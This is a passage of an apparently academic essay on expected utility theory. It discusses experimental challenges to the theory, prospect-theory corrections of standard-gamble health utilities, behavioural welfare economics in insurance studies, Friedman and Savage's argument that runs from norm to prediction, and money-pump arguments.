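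McGranaghan, Nielsen, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid assumptions about errors in choices by asking people to state amounts of money. Each of 900 online participants stated the prize that would make the two options equally good, once for the original pair and once for the pair with smaller chances. Under expected utility theory, the two amounts should be the same. If people are as likely to state too much as too little, their errors cancel in the average, and any remaining difference reflects a preference. The researchers found no evidence of a systematic common-ratio preference. They then gave the same people ordinary choices and showed how noise could produce the familiar effect in those choices.

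If this is right, some of the best-known evidence against expected utility theory is compatible with the theory, assuming that people choose unreliably. Such choices would be random errors, rather than tastes that a norm has to respect or mistakes in one direction that an adviser could correct. However, the average may hide people whose preferences depart from the theory in opposite directions. Asking for amounts is not a neutral method either, because people's answers to such questions often disagree with their choices. The study casts doubt on inferring preferences from counts of choices more clearly than it shows what people prefer.

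### Boxes of money without risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, suggests that even a stable pattern may not come from attitudes to risk. He described each lottery as 100 boxes of money, and the subject received the contents of one box opened at random. In one lottery, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 held nothing. Each lottery had a "deterministic mirror" with the same boxes, which paid the average of all 100, or $22.50 for certain in this example. Subjects valued 12 lotteries and their mirrors by choosing between each set of boxes and a rising list of simple sums of money.

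A cautious person can reasonably value the lottery at less than $22.50, but the mirror is a complicated way of writing $22.50, so nobody has a good reason to value it at any other amount. Oprea nevertheless found the fourfold pattern in the mirrors, about 97 per cent as strong as in the lotteries, and loss aversion about 80 per cent as strong. The people who departed furthest from the average payoff in one task tended to do so in the other (a correlation of 0.62 for departures in the expected direction). Of the subjects in the main experiment, 82 per cent showed the pattern in the mirrors, and only 14 per cent showed it in the lotteries alone. Oprea ran several variations, with 673 subjects in all, and got similar results. Changing the method of asking for valuations affected the answers about four times as much as removing the risk.

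He concludes that probability weighting and loss aversion are largely systematic mistakes, which people make because it is hard to value something divided into many parts. On this view, a person who pays too much for a small chance of $25 is using a rough method that leads her to overvalue it, rather than showing a fondness for long shots. The same method leads her to overvalue a tenth of $25 as well.

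Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu reanalysed his data in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment* (2025) and attributed the match between lotteries and mirrors to a confusing design. Three quarters of the subjects had made at least one error on the comprehension questions, and the match came from this group. They also chose plainly worse options 5 to 10 times as often as people in earlier studies. Someone who does not understand that a mirror pays a certain amount will value it as a lottery, so the experiment will find the same pattern in both. Among the remaining quarter, the pattern in the mirrors seemed to disappear at the median.

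Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the mean still shows the pattern in the careful quarter, and that the median is a poor summary of these data. Both summaries can be accurate. If 60 of 100 people value a mirror correctly at $22.50 and the other 40 say $15, the median is right and the mean is $3 too low. The typical careful subject would then make no mistake, while a sizeable minority would make the mistake we would expect from prospect theory. That would show that difficulty alone can produce the pattern, but not that it produces most of what we see in lotteries.

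Even if Oprea's figures hold up for everyone, they do not refute prospect theory as a description of behaviour. An economist who uses it as Friedman would have cares only whether it predicts how people value lotteries, and in this experiment it did. The same results in mirrors would extend the range of choices it predicts. On Data Colada, a blog on research methods, one of the critics makes the related complaint that Oprea's paper does not explain how complexity leads to the same predictions as prospect theory.

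The findings matter more to someone who reads decision weights and loss aversion as tastes, since a taste for risk cannot explain how people value something without risk. But they do not show how much of any particular lottery valuation is a mistake. We know the correct value of a mirror, so we can tell that a subject who says $18 has undervalued it by $4.50. The correct value of a lottery depends on how much she dislikes risk, so $18 might be a mistake, a preference or some of each. Oprea's tasks also did not include the Allais choices. If overweighting comes from the difficulty of the arithmetic, that difficulty is a less obvious explanation for taking a guaranteed $500,000, the one option in Allais's problem that needs no arithmetic.

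## Advice for people who violate the theory

An economist can leave open whether someone who values a lottery at $18 is making a mistake or is just cautious, but a doctor who wants to apply expected utility theory for a patient has to decide, because he has to turn her answers into utilities before he can recommend anything.

### How decision analysts work

Howard Raiffa, who with Bell and Tversky separated prescriptive claims from normative ones, helped found decision analysis, a method for applying expected utility theory to a client's problem. The analyst breaks the decision into parts that the client can judge one at a time, then combines those judgments using the expected utility formula.

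Suppose a woman with severe arthritis is considering an operation. A decision analyst first lists with her the options, including waiting a year, and what might follow from each. Hospital records may supply some of the probabilities he needs. He can infer the others, as in Savage's theory, by asking the surgeon to choose between a bet on the operation's success and bets on drawing a red ball from an urn. He then measures the woman's utilities with similar questions and tells her which option has the highest expected utility.

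Then he asks whether she agrees. If she doesn't, they may have left out something she cares about, such as being unable to pick up her grandson for three months, or she may no longer believe one of her answers. He also varies the numbers to see which ones matter. Suppose the operation cures 70 per cent of patients, leaves 25 per cent as they were and kills 5 per cent. If full health has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, the operation has the higher expected utility whenever her present condition has a utility below 0.93. If she is sure that its utility is well below that, they don't need to measure it precisely.

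### The standard gamble

When the recommendation does depend on the utility of a medical condition, analysts often measure it with the standard gamble. The woman imagines choosing between living with her arthritis for the rest of her life and a treatment that restores her to full health with probability p and otherwise kills her within a week. She takes the treatment if p is 99 per cent and refuses it if p is 50 per cent. The interviewer alternates between high and low values of p until she cannot choose. If that happens at 90 per cent, and full health has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, her condition has a utility of 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.90. The proof of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem constructs utilities in the same way, which is why many health economists treated the standard gamble as the benchmark for other methods.

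These simple questions are strange to answer. In a study of rheumatoid arthritis in van Osch (2007), *The construction of health state utilities*, 45 healthy people answered questions of this kind and others about length of life. They could change earlier answers, and at the end of each series they had to confirm that the two options were equally good. The researchers excluded two people from the analysis. One explained that "God decides what will happen, not I," and the other thought 76 years was far too short a life to be offered, because both grandparents were well at 90.

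A more general difficulty affects people who answer willingly. The woman's 90 per cent shows that her condition has a utility of 0.90 only if she treated the chances as expected utility theory requires, and experiments suggest that she probably didn't. Bleichrodt (2002), in *A new explanation for the difference between time trade-off utilities and standard gamble utilities*, writes that deciding which treatment to recommend is a normative exercise, but finding out a patient's utilities is "a descriptive activity". A doctor who accepts the theory as a norm can use her utilities to recommend a treatment, but to get them from her answers he needs an accurate account of how she answers questions.

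People can give inconsistent answers when interviewers ask for the same comparison in two ways. Suppose a man says that 15 more years of life for certain would be as good as an even chance of 40 years or immediate death. If we then ask him what chance of 40 years, with immediate death otherwise, would be as good as 15 years for certain, he should say 50 per cent. Researchers who measure utilities both ways, fixing the probability in one method and the sure outcome in the other, get systematically different results.

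### From 0.90 to 0.65

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, proposed that analysts interpret a client's answers with prospect theory, which allows for probability weighting and loss aversion. The analyst then uses the resulting utilities in the expected utility formula to decide what to recommend.

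Let U be the utility of the woman's condition. If she treats that condition as her starting point, full health is a gain of 1 − U and death is a loss of U. In prospect theory she is indifferent when the weighted gain balances the weighted loss:

w⁺(p)(1 − U) = λw⁻(1 − p)U

Here w⁺ and w⁻ are the decision weights for gains and losses, and λ measures loss aversion. Solving for U gives

U = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λw⁻(1 − p)).

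Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 weighting function is w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ). They estimated γ at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, and λ at 2.25. With these figures, the 90 per cent chance of full health has a weight of 0.712 and the 10 per cent chance of death a weight of 0.170, so

U = 0.712 / (0.712 + 2.25 × 0.170) = 0.65.

This agrees with the table of corrected utilities from the 2001 paper, which Doctor, Bleichrodt and Lin (2010) reprint in *Health Utility Bias*. There, an answer of 0.90 becomes 0.650, 0.95 becomes 0.760 and 0.50 becomes 0.292. On this account, the woman required a 90 per cent chance of a cure partly because she gave the risk of death more weight than its one-in-ten probability, and only partly because her arthritis is bearable.

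The correction can reverse a recommendation. Suppose a drug would remove all her arthritis symptoms but shorten her remaining life from ten years to eight. If every year counts equally, eight healthy years are worth 8. Ten years with arthritis are worth 9 at the uncorrected utility of 0.90 and 6.5 at the corrected utility of 0.65, so the analyst advises against the drug without the correction and for it with the correction. The drug involves no gamble, so her attitude to risk should not affect the choice, which is a good reason to remove its influence from the measurement.

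Advising her is more awkward when the operation has an 80 per cent chance of a cure and a 20 per cent chance of death. Its expected utility is 0.80, so the analyst advises her to refuse it if her current condition has a utility of 0.90 and to have it if that utility is 0.65. But she has already told him that she would refuse any such operation with less than a 90 per cent chance of success.

The correction also depends on what she takes as her starting point. The formulas in van Osch's study cover three possibilities, which give these results for an answer of 90 per cent:

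| Starting point | How she sees the gamble | Formula | Utility of her condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full health | Nothing to gain | 1 − w⁻(0.10) | 0.83 |
| Death | Nothing to lose | w⁺(0.90) | 0.71 |
| Her condition | A possible gain and a possible loss | As above | 0.65 |

van Osch thinks the last is the most plausible, because the condition stays fixed while the chances change, and because the instructions asked people to imagine it as their present state. That seems right for an interview like this one, though little is known about which starting point people actually adopt.

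### Evidence for the corrected figures

Researchers don't know the true utility of arthritis, so they test the correction by checking whether it makes different methods of measuring utility agree. In their own experiment, Bleichrodt and colleagues found that it removed the discrepancy between methods that fix the probability and methods that fix the sure outcome.

Another comparison uses the time trade-off, which asks how many years in full health would be as good as, say, 20 years with the condition. An answer of 14 gives a utility of 0.70. The standard gamble usually gives higher utilities, and the traditional explanation was that people care less about distant years and so give them up too readily in the time trade-off. Bleichrodt objects that if this were the only reason, standard gamble utilities would match people's other preferences at least as well as time trade-off utilities do,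 and several studies have found that they match them less well. He argues that probability weighting and loss aversion both raise standard gamble utilities in most cases, while the errors in the time trade-off act in opposite directions and may roughly cancel.

Doctor and colleagues used ratings as a benchmark. People's ratings of a condition on a numerical scale depend on which other conditions are on the list, but these errors differ from study to study and should shrink in the average. Across 16 studies, utilities from the standard gamble were 0.23 standard deviations higher than ratings. Correcting for probability weighting alone reduced the gap to 0.09, and the full correction left the utilities 0.01 below the ratings, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had to correct each study's average instead of each person's answer, which is not quite the same calculation,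 and they accept that ratings may have a consistent, undiscovered bias.

The comparison is also less independent than it looks. In 19 studies, Doctor and colleagues found no significant difference between ratings and the time trade-off, and they took this as a sign that the time trade-off is about right. But in van Osch's data the corrected standard gamble was well below the time trade-off, and the conclusion there was that the time trade-off is too high. If researchers can decide which method is biased after seeing the results, they will find it hard to discover that the correction is wrong. The agreement between the two ways of asking about one gamble is better evidence, because expected utility theory allows no difference between them.

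### One patient and the average patient

Tversky and Kahneman's figures are medians for 25 graduate students choosing among sums of money, and the woman with arthritis may be quite unlike them. If she weights probabilities as they did but gives no extra weight to losses, the formula gives her a utility of 0.81. If she answers exactly as expected utility theory requires, her utility is 0.90 and the corrected figure is 0.25 too low.

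In *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, Harrison and Swarthout (2016) paid students real money and found that most behaved as if they considered only the net payment, even when the experimenters worded part of it as a loss. This result may not carry over to the standard gamble, because a patient can hardly treat death as a matter of wording. Harrison and Swarthout also complain that many researchers borrow the parameters of prospect theory from earlier studies instead of estimating them.

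Taking the woman's answer at face value does not avoid the problem, because it amounts to setting γ and λ to 1 for every patient. If most people are loss averse, an average is a better guess about a stranger. Measuring the individual is more sensible, and van Osch recommends using a person's own parameters wherever they are available, but notes that they are hard to obtain. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, obtained them for 99 students in Rotterdam by asking about medicines that would lengthen or shorten their lives. When they corrected the standard gamble and the time trade-off for each student, the differences between the two methods disappeared for all three conditions they tested. Each session took about 55 minutes, which a clinic could not easily ask of a sick person, and the extra questions are as hypothetical as the original one.

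Some of the researchers who developed these methods remain cautious about using them. In a more recent paper, *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade-off*, they write that whether and how to allow for loss aversion when valuing health are "still open questions".

### A patient who is simply cautious

Another objection is that the correction treats the woman's caution as an error. Thoma (2022), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, describes someone who values every year of life equally and must choose between a treatment that is certain to shorten her life by two years and one with a 10 per cent chance of shortening it by 18. The second would shorten it by 1.8 years on average. Many people would find it reasonable to choose the first to avoid the terrible outcome, and a growing number of decision theorists agree that rationality permits this.

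In 2002 Bleichrodt defended his correction by arguing that probability weighting and loss aversion are biases, because nobody then regarded any rival to expected utility theory as a viable norm. That premise is no longer safe. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory (2013) is a rival that applies the formula of rank-dependent utility to rational choice, and Thoma reports that it has been popular among philosophers. Lipman and colleagues use the same correction without calling loss aversion irrational.

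An adviser can accept one part of the correction without the other. He may agree that 0.65 measures how bad the arthritis is for the woman, but deny that he should maximise the expectation of that number for her. If he put her weights and her loss aversion back into the calculation, he would advise her to refuse the operation with a 20 per cent risk of death, as she said she would. He would still recommend the drug that shortens her life, since that choice involves no risk. Someone who thinks caution is reasonable can therefore accept the corrected figure as a measurement, and should probably prefer it to the uncorrected one, which mixes her caution with her dislike of arthritis.

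However, some of what the correction removes cannot be reasonable caution. The man who values 15 years as highly as an even chance of 40 should give the matching answer when the question is reversed, however cautious he is, because the two options are the same. If his answer changes with which quantity the interviewer holds fixed, part of it comes from the way the question is asked. Loss aversion could explain this, since people tend to treat the fixed outcome as their starting point. This argument does not apply to probability weighting, which might be a stable attitude that he would defend.

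An adviser who removes both may tell a client to do something she has said she does not want. Li, Li and Wakker (2014), in *If nudge cannot be applied*, use four thought experiments to argue that analysts cannot always avoid such paternalism, though they expect the claim to remain controversial. In the arthritis example, the doctor can mostly avoid it by talking to the patient. Bleichrodt and colleagues recommended their corrected utilities only when interactive sessions to correct the biases are not possible. In a session, the doctor can point out that she would give up three years in ten to be rid of the arthritis but would not accept an 11 per cent risk of death to do so, and ask whether she is comfortable with both answers. She may then accept a lower chance of success. She may also say that losing some years at the end of her life is nothing like dying next week, in which case the assumption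 that every year counts equally was wrong.

If she is unconscious and has left only her answer to the standard gamble, somebody else has to decide. Buchak thinks that people choosing for someone else must defer to that person's attitude to risk when they know it, so her relatives should refuse the operation with the 20 per cent risk. The philosopher Luc Bovens thinks that they may reasonably be even more cautious than she would be. Thoma suggests that the answer depends on why she is cautious. If she values avoiding the risk for its own sake, operating would deprive her of something she values even if it cured her. If caution is only her way of pursuing a long and healthy life, the case for deferring to it is weaker, and a relative who chose the operation could say that he had pursued her own ends in a riskier way. A single number from the standard gamble, corrected or not, does not distinguish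 between these two kinds of caution.

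## Expected utility as a measure of welfare

A government that regulates insurance makes decisions for millions of people it cannot interview, so it faces much the same problem as the doctor with an unconscious patient. Economists traditionally judged A to be better for a person than B if she chose A over B. This rule gives no answer when she chooses A under one description of the options and B under another.

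Many behavioural economists therefore distinguish what people choose from what they would choose if they made no mistakes. In this approach, called behavioural welfare economics, they assume that each person has coherent "latent" preferences, that errors make choices depart from them, and that policy should serve the latent preferences. Hausman calls the method of recovering these preferences "purification". An economist can believe that expected utility theory describes choices badly and still use it to measure how well off a choice leaves someone, as Bleichrodt and colleagues did with their corrected utilities in medicine.

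### Eleven dollars for a policy

Researchers who test new insurance products in poor countries often measure success by how many people buy them. Harrison and Ng (2016), in *Evaluating the Expected Welfare Gain from Insurance*, objected that if buying a policy proves that the buyer gains from it, nobody could ever find that an insurance decision had made someone worse off. They had 111 people each make 80 choices between two lotteries and used those choices to estimate each person's attitude to risk. They then used each estimate to judge that person's 24 decisions about whether to insure.

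Suppose a woman's lottery choices fit the square-root curve. She has $60 and a 20 per cent chance of losing $39, and for $11 she can buy a policy that would repay the whole loss. With the policy she has $49 for certain. Without it, her expected utility is

0.8√60 + 0.2√21 ≈ 7.113

which is also the utility of a certain $50.60. Buying the policy therefore leaves her $1.60 worse off, and she should pay no more than $9.40 for it.

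She buys the insurance anyway. If we take the purchase at face value, she prefers $49 to the gamble, so her utility curve must flatten more sharply than we thought. With Bernoulli's logarithmic curve, for example, the gamble is worth $48.64 to her, and she gains 36 cents by insuring. Our judgment of her welfare depends on whether we trust her 80 choices between lotteries or her one choice about insurance.

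Suppose a second woman has the same curve, but her lottery choices also show probability weighting. As rank-dependent utility allows, she gives a weight of 0.61 to the 80 per cent chance of keeping her $60 and 0.39 to the loss. Going without insurance is then worth only $42.41 to her, and buying insurance is consistent with her other choices.

| Buyer | How the economist judges the purchase | Value of going without | Gain from buying |
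|---|---|---|---|
| First woman | By the curve from her lottery choices | $50.60 | −$1.60 |
| First woman | At face value, with a logarithmic curve | $48.64 | $0.36 |
| Second woman | By her curve and her decision weights | $42.41 | $6.59 |
| Second woman | By her curve, treating the weights as errors | $50.60 | −$1.60 |

An economist would reach the last verdict only if they believed that people's latent preferences fit expected utility theory. Gao, Harrison and Tchernis (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics and Risk Preferences*, reanalysed the 111 people's decisions and kept each person's probability weights, so they count a purchase as a mistake only if it conflicts with the buyer's own estimated attitude to risk. Bleichrodt and colleagues would instead remove the weights.

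*Welfare consequences of the compound risks of index insurance* (Harrison, Martínez-Correa and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to index insurance, a more confusing product. It pays out when a measurement such as rainfall crosses a threshold, so a farmer may lose her crop and receive nothing, or receive money without a loss. The researchers offered such policies to 202 students, who made 54 decisions each. The students bought in 59 per cent of cases, while their estimated attitudes to risk justified buying in only 50 per cent.

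About a fifth of the students consistently violated the reduction of compound lotteries, and they bought 70 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for the others. When the researchers multiplied out the chances for them, both groups bought 59 per cent of the time. This is good evidence of error, since the students could have worked out the multiplied chances themselves from what they already knew about the policy.

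The welfare figures are less convincing. The students who violated reduction chose correctly, by their own estimated preferences, in 44 per cent of decisions without the help and 49 per cent with it. Tossing a coin would give about 50 per cent. Either these students chose no better than chance, or choices between lotteries are a poor guide to what people want from insurance.

### The argument from error

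An economist who removes the second woman's weights is overruling a purchase that fits everything else she does. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. People's choices violate the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. These violations are errors by people's own lights.
3. Without such errors, people's preferences would satisfy the axioms.
4. Policy should follow the preferences that people would have without errors.

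If all four are true, policy should serve preferences that fit the expected utility formula, even when people's choices do not fit it. Few economists dispute that people violate the axioms, although random noise may explain some of the violations. It is much less clear whether the violations are errors by people's own standards.

Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed the best-known test of this in their book *Nudge* (2008). A nudge changes how people see their options without removing any, and is meant to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". They think people often make decisions they would not make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control. The test is attractive because a government can apply it without deciding what is good for anyone.

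Some choices clearly fail the test. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, give the example of energy companies that sell the same product at different prices. Customers who face complicated tariffs often miss the cheapest supplier, and we can safely assume they would rather have paid less. Because the product is the same, the tariffs can be ranked by price without relying on anyone's judgement.

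No independent standard ranks a coffee mug against a sum of money. In a 1990 experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, the median value of a mug was $3.12 among students who could choose between the mug and money, and $7.12 among students who already had the mug and could sell it, though both groups could leave with the same things. Few people would say that being given the mug first is a good reason to value it more than twice as highly. But, as Infante and colleagues point out, we still can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

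If three of a person's choices form a cycle, the axioms don't identify which one is mistaken, because reversing any one of them would make her preferences transitive. According to Dietrich and colleagues, an economist who wants to recover the person's latent preferences must therefore find a fault in how she made a particular choice. Savage called his preference for Gamble 4 an error, but he found it by reflecting on his own tastes, which a policymaker cannot do for him.

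The first woman's choices raise the same difficulty. Her insurance purchase conflicts with her lottery choices, and the calculation that she lost $1.60 assumes that the purchase was the mistake. Her eighty lottery choices give a more reliable estimate than a single choice would, but only of how she chooses between lotteries. She may have thought harder about insurance, which she has bought before, than about the eightieth pair of gambles.

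The "as judged by themselves" test could in principle settle the matter. We could show her the calculation and ask whether she regrets buying. If she says she now sees that the insurance was overpriced, the purchase was an error in her own judgment. If she says she enjoyed not having to worry, our description of the outcomes was incomplete. A policy for millions of strangers can't rely on such conversations, so Dietrich and colleagues argue that it can only correct what almost everyone would accept as an error. Violations of the independence axiom do not meet that standard, since many people who have heard the argument for the axiom still violate it.

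Infante and colleagues raise this objection to the correction for probability weights. The method treats someone who makes the Allais choices as if she had misjudged the probabilities. But the experimenter told her that Gamble 2 carries a 1 per cent chance of nothing, and she would give that figure if asked. She would have made a mistake if she had been trying to calculate expected utilities and had used the wrong numbers. Hardly anybody chooses that way, so a choice that departs from the theory need not result from an error in reasoning.

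### Cake at the front of the counter

The premise that people's preferences would satisfy the axioms if they made no errors is a claim about hypothetical people. Infante and colleagues examine it with Thaler and Sunstein's example of a cafeteria where customers tend to take whichever food is displayed most prominently. The director has to put something at the front. Thaler and Sunstein want her to choose the display that makes the customers best off, so she needs to know what a customer called Joe would prefer if he made no errors.

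Infante and colleagues therefore imagine SuperReasoner, who is exactly like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all published information. He knows precisely what cake would do to his arteries and how much he would enjoy it. But there may be no formula for weighing health against enjoyment, in which case his intelligence would not settle the comparison. Suppose his reasons leave it open. Like Joe, he still feels drawn to whatever is at the front of the counter, and no principle of sound reasoning forbids him to take it. His choice would then depend on the display, although he has made no error.

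If a rational person must rank cake against fruit, as the completeness axiom requires, SuperReasoner could make up a ranking to satisfy the axiom. But Joe did not already have that ranking, and the director has no way of discovering it.

Infante and colleagues conclude that behavioural welfare economics assumes an "inner rational agent" trapped in a psychological shell. Psychologists have described the shell in detail, but nobody has shown that the agent exists. We have no reason to expect a separate, complete set of preferences in the slow, deliberate thinking that Kahneman calls System 2, which some economists might identify with the agent. Deliberate thinking evolved later than automatic thinking and may mainly support it.

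The cafeteria example shows that people's latent preferences may have gaps, not that people have no latent preferences at all. Joe, for example, surely prefers the cheaper of two identical cakes. How much the gaps matter depends on the size of the gain or loss an economist wants to measure. If the first woman's attitude to risk is definite only within limits, she may have no latent preference about an $11 policy but a clear one about a $30 policy.

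### Defences and alternatives

Hausman regards preferences as judgements, and he defends purification because people can judge badly, for instance through inattention or overconfidence. He thinks preferences are usually good evidence of what makes a life go well, though satisfying them is not itself what makes it go well. Purification removes some of the bad evidence. Infante and colleagues replied to his comments in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), where they acknowledged that he does not fully endorse the approach they had attacked. But Hausman also accepts that sound reasoning may leave some options unranked, whereas an expected utility calculation ranks them all.

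A later defence, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, distinguishes procedural rationality, which is about how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which is about whether her attitudes fit together. On the structural view, purified preferences need not come from an inner agent who reasons, which answers the objection that such an agent is bad psychology. But this view does not obviously help us choose between $3.12 and $7.12, since a student who held to either value in both situations would be equally coherent.

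Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest use of the theory, which they call regularisation. An economist who models unemployment by region has to assign each worker one home, although some workers have two and others none, but does not claim to have discovered where they really live. Similarly, a doctor with an unconscious patient could fit the patient's earlier, inconsistent answers to expected utility theory because the doctor needs a consistent basis for deciding. Bleichrodt and colleagues sometimes defend their method in similar terms, as the best available when somebody must decide from poor data. This defence allows the doctor to use the resulting number, but not to say that the patient's answers were mistakes.

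Sugden would rather judge public policies by the opportunities they give people, because citizens who know that their choices vary with context may still want officials to respect those choices. Bernheim (2021), in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics*, replies to Sugden's criticisms and argues that this alternative also has limitations. The index insurance experiment suggests one limitation, which is that the opportunity to buy insurance is worth less to people who cannot work out when it will pay out.

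*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) bases welfare on choice without assuming latent preferences. It describes a choice by the options and by "ancillary conditions", such as the wording or the time of day, that may affect what a person chooses but that a planner treats as irrelevant to the person's welfare. Option x is better for her than y if, under all conditions, she never chooses y when x is available. If she sometimes chooses x over y and sometimes y over x, the method does not rank them.

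Suppose the first woman would pay up to $13 for the policy when an insurer offers it, but only $9.40 when an experimenter presents the same choice as a pair of lotteries. Buying at $8 is then better for her than going without, and buying at $15 is worse. At $11 her choices conflict, so they don't establish whether buying is better or worse for her, whereas the expected utility calculation gave a loss of $1.60.

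Bernheim and Rangel accept this ambiguity, but they also let an analyst discard choices that are a poor guide to welfare. According to Dietrich and colleagues, the method ignores choices in which the person misperceived her options. For example, an analyst could discard index insurance purchases by students who did not understand the probabilities. The analyst must still judge whether a person was mistaken about facts, such as when the policy pays, but not how much risk she should accept.

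Bernheim and Rangel's method does not treat the Allais choices as a mistake. Someone who always takes Gamble 1 over Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 over Gamble 3, has chosen consistently within each pair, and the method does not also require her choices to satisfy independence. By this standard, Gamble 4 is better for her than Gamble 3. If she switches to Gamble 3 when she sees Savage's table of tickets, the method counts neither choice as an error and no longer ranks the two gambles. An economist who adopts this approach no longer has to defend latent preferences, but gives up expected utility as the measure of welfare.

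## Arguments that pass from one role to the other

An economist who measures welfare by expected utility assumes that people would satisfy the axioms if they made no errors. Friedman and Savage went further in *The Expected-Utility Hypothesis and the Measurability of Utility* (1952), arguing that because the axioms appeal to people as principles, people probably obey them. If this argument is sound, a reader who finds the independence axiom reasonable has some evidence about how other people buy insurance.

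### From norm to prediction

Friedman and Savage called this evidence "indirect", since it did not come from the decisions they wanted to predict. Starmer finds two versions of the argument in their paper. In one, the axioms bring to mind many predictions that anybody can check by "casual observation", and these predictions have held up. Starmer doubts that daily life offers many such checks, because most axioms say only how one choice should fit with another. To check whether a customer's choices are consistent, a waiter who sees her choose soup over salad one day, and salad over melon the next, must also see her choose between soup and melon. If casual observation means imagining one's own choices, the results are not independent evidence, because someone who has just agreed that she would never deliberately violate an axiom tends to imagine herself obeying it.

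The other version starts from the reader's own reaction. Friedman and Savage expected him to find each axiom "introspectively very appealing" and to agree that he would not deliberately violate it. They took this as some reason to think that people do avoid flagrant violations. Starmer writes out the step from the first claim to the second:

- **P1:** The agent accepts the axiom as a principle she would not deliberately violate.
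- **P2:** The agent probably behaves in accordance with the axiom.

P1 is about a person's judgement and P2 is about her behaviour, so P1 can be true when P2 is false. To get from one to the other we need a linking premise, such as:

- **P3:** Agents rarely act against principles that they believe they would not deliberately violate.

P3 is a descriptive claim, and the appeal of the axioms is no evidence for it. Savage is a counterexample. He had made the sure-thing principle the centre of his theory, yet he violated it over lunch because he had not noticed that it applied.

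Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment comes close to a direct test of P3. Their subjects violated axioms they had accepted at least as often as axioms they had not accepted. The experimenters chose problems that tend to provoke violations, so people may violate the axioms less often in ordinary life.

A defender of P3 could say that independence is not a compelling principle, so violations of it prove little. Starmer answers with the example of a disease that threatens 600 people. Almost everyone agrees that a choice between two programmes to fight it should not depend on whether they are described in terms of lives saved or deaths, yet the wording changed most people's choices.

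### Minds, lessons and markets

P3 would be more plausible if we knew of a mechanism that brings people's choices into line with their principles. Perhaps people consult their principles before they choose, but Friedman could not use this explanation without giving up the "as if" reading. Starmer adds that existing theories of how people decide mostly count against such a mechanism. In the model of Payne, Bettman and Johnson, for example, people pick a rule of thumb by weighing accuracy against effort, which gives no reason to expect the consistency that the axioms require.

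Experience is another candidate. In the mug experiment, students who owned a mug asked far more for it than other students thought it was worth. Starmer reports that such gaps between buying and selling prices shrink when people take part repeatedly in certain auctions, including one in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. One possible explanation is that people are used to haggling, and so ask for more than a thing is worth to them. Someone who values a mug at $5 but asks for $7 misses the sale when the price settles at $6, and may ask for $5 next time. Starmer and two colleagues found some support for this explanation in 2003.

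In auctions of this kind, people get many chances to learn and see the results quickly. People buy fire insurance much less often, and a household that has no fire learns almost nothing about whether its policy was a good buy. Similarly, a person who takes Allais's Gamble 1 and then Gamble 4 gets no sign that she has made a mistake, whatever she wins.

Perhaps people violate a principle only until somebody shows them that they are doing so, a weaker claim than P3 and closer to what Friedman and Savage meant by "deliberately". But when Nielsen and Rehbeck showed subjects that their choices conflicted with an axiom, the subjects changed their choices less than half the time. Even if everyone had changed, we could predict only the choices of people who have had the axioms explained to them, and few insurance buyers have.

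Competition might instead make people's behaviour fit the axioms. If markets drive out firms that stray far from maximum profit, as Friedman argued in 1953, perhaps they also put people who violate the axioms at a disadvantage. Starmer thinks this reading of the 1952 argument best fits Friedman's method, though nothing in the paper suggests that it was intended.

Markets may not favour investors who satisfy the axioms. Suppose two investors can bet at even odds on a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, ten times in a row. The first has the utility function u(x) = x. Every dollar she stakes on heads returns $1.20 on average, so she stakes everything she owns each time. She satisfies every axiom but has a 99.4 per cent chance of losing everything. The second follows a family rule of always staking a fifth of what he has. He never goes broke, so the market would probably eliminate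 only the first investor.

A supporter of Friedman can reply that the second investor behaves as if he were maximising the expected logarithm of his wealth, as Bernoulli recommended. That is true, and we could predict that survivors in this market will bet roughly as he does. But the prediction depends on what happens in this market to people who lose their money, and we could make it without knowing whether anyone finds the axioms appealing. If competition explains why people's choices fit the theory, P1 contributes nothing to the argument.

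### Exploiting circular preferences

Money-pump arguments suggest how other people could enforce the axioms. Suppose a woman prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to an orange, and an orange to an apple, and would pay at least 10p for each improvement. She has an apple. A trader sells her an orange for the apple and 10p, then a banana for the orange and 10p, and then her apple back for the banana and 10p. She now has the apple she started with and 30p less, and the trader can begin again.

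Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, points out that she can escape if she knows what the trader is planning. She can see that once she has the banana she will pay for the apple, so accepting the second trade means ending up with an apple and less money. She prefers the orange to that, so she makes the first trade and refuses the second. Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers, and the trader announces all of them in advance:

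1. For 10p, the trader will go away and leave her with the apple.
2. If she refuses, he will offer her a banana for the apple.
3. If she refuses that too, he will offer her an orange for the apple and then leave.

At the third offer she would take the orange. So at the second she is choosing between a banana and an orange, and would take the banana. At the first she is therefore choosing between a banana and an apple that costs her 10p, and she pays for the apple. She could have kept the apple for nothing by refusing all three offers, and this time she pays because she looks ahead.

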